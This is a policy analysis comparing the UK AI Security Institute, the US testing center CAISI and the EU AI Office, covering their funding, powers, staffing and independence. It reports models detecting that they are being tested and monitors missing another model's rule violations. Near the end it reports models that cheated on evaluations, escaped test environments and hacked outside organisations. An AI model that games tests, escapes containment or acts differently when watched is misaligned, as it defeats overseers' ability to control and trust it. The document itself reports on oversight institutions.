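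The letter cited figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to a summary on a German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, they directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of 2026. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

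On whether humans can keep control, the letter drew on AISI's tests as well as company data.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Test runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test | 85% |
| Known rule violations by another model that GPT-6.2 Astra missed when checking its behaviour | 19% |
| The same, when it could also read the other model's written reasoning | 51% |
| Share of about 100,000 flagged records of agents' work at Anthropic that a human read | About 1 in 2,000 |

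The first figure is a problem for AISI. The testers had tried to disguise their tests, and a model that can detect a test may behave better than it would in normal use. The third figure is surprising, since extra information should make checking easier. The other model's reasoning may have made its violations look justified.

AISI can measure a model's behaviour independently, but it relies on companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. If a company exaggerated the figure to impress investors, or understated it to avoid regulation, AISI would have trouble proving it.

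AISI published a background paper, *Technical primer*, on the same day. It explains that better AI can do more research, which can in turn produce better AI, and that this cycle could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards. It also notes that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Together, the two documents would have given a prime minister a fair account of the uncertainty.

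Burnham acted on the letter quickly. On 30 November he read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs, and Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham said humans must stay in control of AI, called for independent experts to check developers' work, possibly from inside the companies, and credited Sunak with founding the institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered its testing services to companies and other countries.

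Burnham's intervention had other causes besides AISI's letter. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and he told the MPs that he was also acting on talks with company leaders and other governments. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI wrote to him. Even so, he quoted AISI's work within a day of receiving it, and few of the advisers, fellows and assessment offices described earlier have had that response from a prime minister. The announcement gave AISI no new powers, however, so his requests to companies were not binding.

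### Should AISI become a regulator?

No law establishes AISI, so the ministers who created it could close it without asking Parliament. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising legislation on the most powerful AI models, and a written answer from March 2025 still promised a public consultation. But when an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords much the same answer that October, and a minister repeated it in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

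The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is that the same model can help a doctor, a bank or a school, and the regulators of those fields know what harm looks like there. But some of the risks AISI studies arise earlier. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and no medical or financial regulator is responsible for what happens in that period. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds merit in relying on existing regulators but notes that many lack resources, powers and technical expertise. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that no single body coordinates them.

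Supporters of a stronger AISI want Parliament to give it a legal basis and regulatory powers, as PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues. They can point out that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Britain also has very few people who can test a frontier model, and AISI already employs many of them, so a separate regulator would have to compete with it for staff.

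There are good arguments against making AISI a regulator too. Companies now show it their weaknesses partly because AISI helps fix them. If its findings could lead to a fine or a ban, the companies' lawyers would probably want to approve every disclosure. A regulator also needs investigators, lawyers and decisions that can withstand an appeal, whereas AISI attracts researchers by letting them choose projects and publish. As a regulator, AISI would sometimes have to judge safeguards that its own staff had helped improve.

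The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eleven days before AISI's letter, identifies ten gaps in Britain's defences. It treats the lack of statutory powers over model access separately from the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity. This suggests that Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models, including those a company uses only internally, and leave the power to stop a release with ministers or another regulator. AISI would still be mainly a research body. Companies might become more guarded with it, but they could no longer end a difficult investigation by withdrawing access.

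AISI would be harder to close if the law gave it a task that others depended on, such as testing models before a regulator could make a decision. A law that merely confirmed its existence would protect it much less. The US Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it had been established by statute.

The government's position has softened. In September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. This does not commit them to act, but it is more open than the answer Parliament received the year before.

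### Three prime ministers in three years

AISI has worked for Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, and has survived a change of governing party, though each new government could easily have closed it. Burnham's praise for Sunak is especially encouraging, because an institute that one party sees as its rival's creation can lose its funding after the next election.

Its mandate has been less stable. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI still studies whether models behave as their developers intend, and much of its letter to Burnham was about this, so the core of its research seems to have survived the renaming.

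AISI's independence from its own government hasn't been tested as clearly as its independence from companies. It has repeatedly told companies that their safeguards don't work, and they have kept giving it access. The November letter to the prime minister was alarming, but he was already preparing to act on AI and asked AISI to publish it. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, for example that a model they had just bought for public services was unsafe. The government would have several reasons to want such a finding kept quiet, because it now hopes to attract investment from AI companies, buys services from some of them and relies on their cooperation for AISI's tests.

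AISI's closeness to the prime minister has helped it get staff, money and attention, but that closeness would be a weakness under a prime minister who didn't care about AI. AISI's first three years can't show how it would cope. The Office of Technology Assessment was in serious trouble at the same age and recovered, but Congress closed it 18 years later.

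## Two other paths: the US testing center and the EU AI Office

The US testing center (CAISI) and the EU AI Office have tasks similar to AISI's but opposite weaknesses. CAISI has skilled testers but no legal powers, and in 2026 the White House made its main decisions about AI models largely without CAISI. The AI Office can demand documents, examine models and fine companies, but has few staff to do this.

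### From Safety Institute to "Super Intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as Britain's. The administration put the institute in NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST mostly helps companies and rarely punishes them, so it suited an office that depended on their cooperation. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models, and the American and British institutes tested some of the models together before release.

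In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described its new role as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and said the center had the same core mission under a new name. That was a fair reading at the time, since the center stayed in NIST and kept testing models.

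In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models for backdoors. But it must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it may test a company's model and also argue against the EU rules that apply to it.

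### A few dozen people

Press reports put the center's budget at $10 million or $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal IT projects, because the center is spending the loan over two years. In July 2026, AISI had almost six times the larger amount and more than three times as many staff as the center. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and some others, which suggests that the American center employs a few dozen people.

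The gap has probably widened since then. Britain promised AISI more money in October, while the Associated Press reported in November that the American center had lost staff.

Even so, the center has produced good technical work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the center and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack that AISI had already used to test other models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

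The testers also gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. According to the assessment, the network test may overstate the danger because the simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model did something that would normally trigger an alarm.

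For this comparison, the testers used versions of the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. So the companies were still giving the government more than black-box access, and the center had staff who could use it.

### Losing the right to publish

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Companies would take part voluntarily, much as they already did with CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave the center's existing job to a new group.

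A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The center could still test models and share its results inside government.

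Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. But a testing office can publish a general result without the method, as the Kimi K3 assessment mostly did.

The pause was also narrower than later reports suggested. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research", but NIST lists several publications since June. They include assessments of three Chinese models, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people perform a task. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

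One of the three assessments, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, reports that this Chinese model roughly matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. NIST has listed no comparable assessment of a new American model since the order. Most of the models CAISI had publicly assessed before June were also Chinese, so outsiders may not have lost much information that they used to get.

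The pattern still matters for independence, because both the White House and American companies welcome published reports of flaws in Chinese models. A critical report on a leading American model would test whether the center can publish unwelcome findings.

### Kept on staff, left out of decisions

The center's loss of influence is clearest in the government's decisions about particular models. In June the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, issued the order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and threatened AISI's access. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do.

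According to Transformer, none of this had much influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but the pressure on the Commerce Department to work on restoring access came from the treasury secretary and the chief of staff. CAISI also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

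This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds work on AI governance. Other evidence supports the account, though. In May the Commerce Department had removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In the documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the companies credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI might have found some that the companies left out, but Anthropic had publicly credited both CAISI and AISI less than a year earlier.

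Expertise helps a government only if it reaches the people who make decisions. This was easy for AISI in 2026 because its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. A CAISI tester's finding had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reached the White House, where other people already had the president's attention.

Being ignored can also drive away staff, since an office without influence can attract people only with interesting work. The Associated Press reported that staff had left by November but didn't say how many or why, so it is hard to tell how much of the center's technical expertise remains.

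### No permanent head

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after he replaced Collin Burns. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) but gave no reason. Rozen reported for Reuters that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, would run the center temporarily. The department promised a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Quartz (2026).

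In early November, Raman was still doing both jobs, and the vacancy had lasted longer than Fall's time in charge. Raman is well qualified to oversee technical work, but he also has to run the rest of NIST, and a temporary head is in a weak position to object to what the White House wants.

The White House had meanwhile made other arrangements. It finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office then declined to hand over key documents. Outsiders therefore can't check what role the framework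 gives CAISI, although Transformer had heard in July that the role would be "crucial".

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority. One of its four leaders is Scott Kupor, whose agency runs the US Tech Force.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), doesn't name the office. Critics feared that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with Trump might bring the center more prominence and money.

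The second view is worth taking seriously, because distance from the president was one of the center's main problems that summer, and AISI has gained a lot from its closeness to the prime minister. But unlike a published letter to the prime minister, an informal reporting line leaves no record, so if a finding changed between the testers and the public, nobody outside could tell who had changed it. The center would be better protected if staff sent their results to the White House and Congress at the same time.

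### The bill to put the center into law

No statute establishes the center, so a commerce secretary can rename it, reorganise it or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill led by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give it a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

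The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this too little for all the center's duties and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevented a higher figure, because a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the center.

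If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, and the center spends nothing on computing, the proposals would fund the following numbers of staff.

| Yearly budget | Most staff it could pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 40 |
| $20 million (the bill) | 80 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 400 |

The largest sum would have put the center slightly ahead of AISI's regular budget of £66 million, or about $89 million.

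More money wouldn't automatically bring in more testers, because the bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center can hire under special terms. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, again because the right number wasn't clear. If the center had $100 million but a low cap on these experts, it would have to spend much of the money on contractors or generalists.

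The bill had evidently not become law by early November, when the center was still using a different name and receiving $10 million a year. Like Takano's bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 if it hasn't passed. Even if it passes, appropriators will decide the center's actual funding each year, and the Office of Technology Assessment's statute didn't protect that office from appropriators.

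Other proposals would change the center more. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat, would authorise $100 million, according to Transformer. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats wouldn't accept this in that form, which nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also has provisions on the center.

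Some members of Congress want to move the center out of the Commerce Department. That department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. The Energy Department has secure facilities, national security experience, and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The committee's bill calls only for a study of such a move, which seems sensible. A move would disrupt a small team, and the new department would still answer to the president.

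A legal basis would help the office recruit, since candidates could expect it to still exist in three years. A legal basis alone wouldn't have prevented the June pause or given Fall a part in the decision on Mythos. A requirement to publish a summary of each evaluation, or to send the full evaluation to the congressional science committees, would address those problems more directly.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

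The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, inside the department responsible for digital policy. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Under the Act, the office can first require a company to supply documents and information. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate the model, and it can demand access through the company's software interface or to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can then order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers.

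The Commission can interview company employees during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Both could help a small office because an employee who knows where a problem lies can save its staff weeks of reading.

AISI and CAISI depend on companies' goodwill, whereas the AI Office can treat a refusal to cooperate as an offence. This power lets a small staff get a lot of information, because the company has to collect it. But the office still needs people who can tell whether the information is complete.

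### Thirty-six evaluators

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press reported the same week that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The numbers are close enough that they might describe the same team, but the 38 might also be new posts on top of the 36, so they can't safely be added together. Either way, the team is small for a law that covers every major developer selling in the EU.

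AI agents also add to the job. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing them takes deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. Under the Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise many of the systems that companies build from them. When an agent causes harm, officials may have to work out whose case it is before they investigate.

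The EU's staff rules make hiring difficult. Permanent officials normally enter through an open competition, which often takes a year or more and places successful candidates on a list from which departments recruit. The process protects the civil service from favouritism, but a good AI engineer is likely to have accepted another job before it ends.

The AI Office has therefore relied partly on contract agents, whom the Commission can hire more quickly. Its first call for technology specialists, in March 2024, offered posts in function group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract staff. These contracts can last at most six years. If all 36 evaluators had such contracts and stayed for the full term, the unit would still have to replace six every year.

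Basic pay in this group starts at a little over €4,000 a month, or about €50,000 a year. Experienced recruits start higher, many foreigners receive a 16% allowance, and EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. The package is attractive for a recent graduate but less so for an experienced engineer, who could earn up to £145,000 at AISI and far more at a company. The Commission has no equivalent of AISI's technical talent allowance.

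The rules define function group IV work as tasks performed under the supervision of officials or temporary staff. A contract agent who knows more about model testing than any of their colleagues may therefore report to a generalist with a permanent post. The generalist stays when the contract ends, as the National Science Foundation's permanent deputies did, but can carry on the work only if they have learned enough about it.

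EU staff must normally be citizens of a member state. The Commission can make exceptions, but the rule discourages applications from Britain, the United States and Canada, where many experienced researchers come from. AISI, in London, can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, so a French or German researcher can apply to both offices, while a Canadian can get a job at AISI much more easily. Member states also want a fair share of EU posts, which further narrows the choice of candidates.

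### Experts outside the office

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who keep their ordinary jobs and may not work for AI developers. They advise on how to test models and which ones pose a systemic risk. They can also send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete danger in the EU. An alert can lead the office to open an evaluation, and the Commission may appoint panel members to help carry it out.

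The panel gives the office access to senior academics who wouldn't take a junior contract post. It also provides some protection against political pressure, because officials would find it awkward to ignore a written alert from outside experts. But panel members can spare only part of their time, and they don't gain the knowledge of a company that comes from following it daily for years.

Contractors can do some of the testing. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million, close to CAISI's yearly appropriation, for technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The money should buy useful tests, and specialist firms can hire people whom the Commission's nationality rule excludes.

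The office still needs its own experts to specify the tests and judge the results, as does any ministry that buys advice. Enforcement makes this more important because a company facing a fine will hire good engineers to attack the evidence, and the Commission will have to defend a contractor's methods in court. If only the contractor understands those methods, the Commission will depend on a firm that may also want work from AI companies.

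### The first cases

Soon after its powers took effect, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were sent on 24 August 2026, and comments that these "simple" requests were less simple than the term suggests.

Its most important inquiry so far concerns two incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models trying to cheat on their own evaluation had escaped from a secure environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

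Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed in October that the office had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had first read the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. It could then back its judgment with legal force, whereas AISI or CAISI could only have asked again.

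The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had reached any organisation in the EU. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

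The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies, because the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach when the requests became public. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

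The Commission can argue from the wording of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But the companies can reply that this duty begins only when a model falls under the Act, and the courts may eventually have to decide.

The technical question is just as hard. The Commission would have to show that the companies should have foreseen an escape, or that their test environments fell below the standard a careful developer would meet. To argue either point, an official needs to know how laboratories contain agents. Evaluators who can do this are the hardest for the Commission to hire. Two large investigations could occupy much of the unit for months while companies continue to release models.

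### The two offices compared

| | US center (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few dozen | 125 in all roles in late 2025, with 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 |
| Budget | $10 million in 2026, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget, plus about €9 million for outside testing help |
| Legal basis | No statute, and a bill that one House committee has approved | The AI Act and a Commission decision |
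| Powers | Tests models by agreement | Can demand information and access, order changes, restrict sales and fine |
| Publication | Guidance and assessments of Chinese models | Guidance and a code of practice, with companies' replies kept confidential |
| Control | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to a White House office | European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |

The AI Office is better protected from a change of government than the American center. A new Commission couldn't abolish the office's duties without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, while a commerce secretary could close the American center with an announcement. The office's protection isn't complete, since EU legislators have already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models could face similar pressure.

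Neither office is independent of politicians. The Commission decides on fines, and its members also want AI companies to invest in Europe. They have to consider Washington too, because EU fines on American technology companies have angered Trump. The Commission could settle for a promise to improve even if a technical team found a clear violation. But EU law gives outsiders more to examine. The White House can disregard a CAISI finding without giving reasons, while a formal Commission decision has to state its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court.

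The EU's staff shortage looks easier to fix than the American center's lack of influence. The Commission can fund more posts, offer experienced engineers temporary posts at higher grades, and grant more exceptions to the nationality rule, all under existing law. Matching AISI's pay would take longer, because the salary scales apply to the whole EU civil service and only legislators can change them. New recruits would also need time to become effective, and the first investigations may begin before they are ready.
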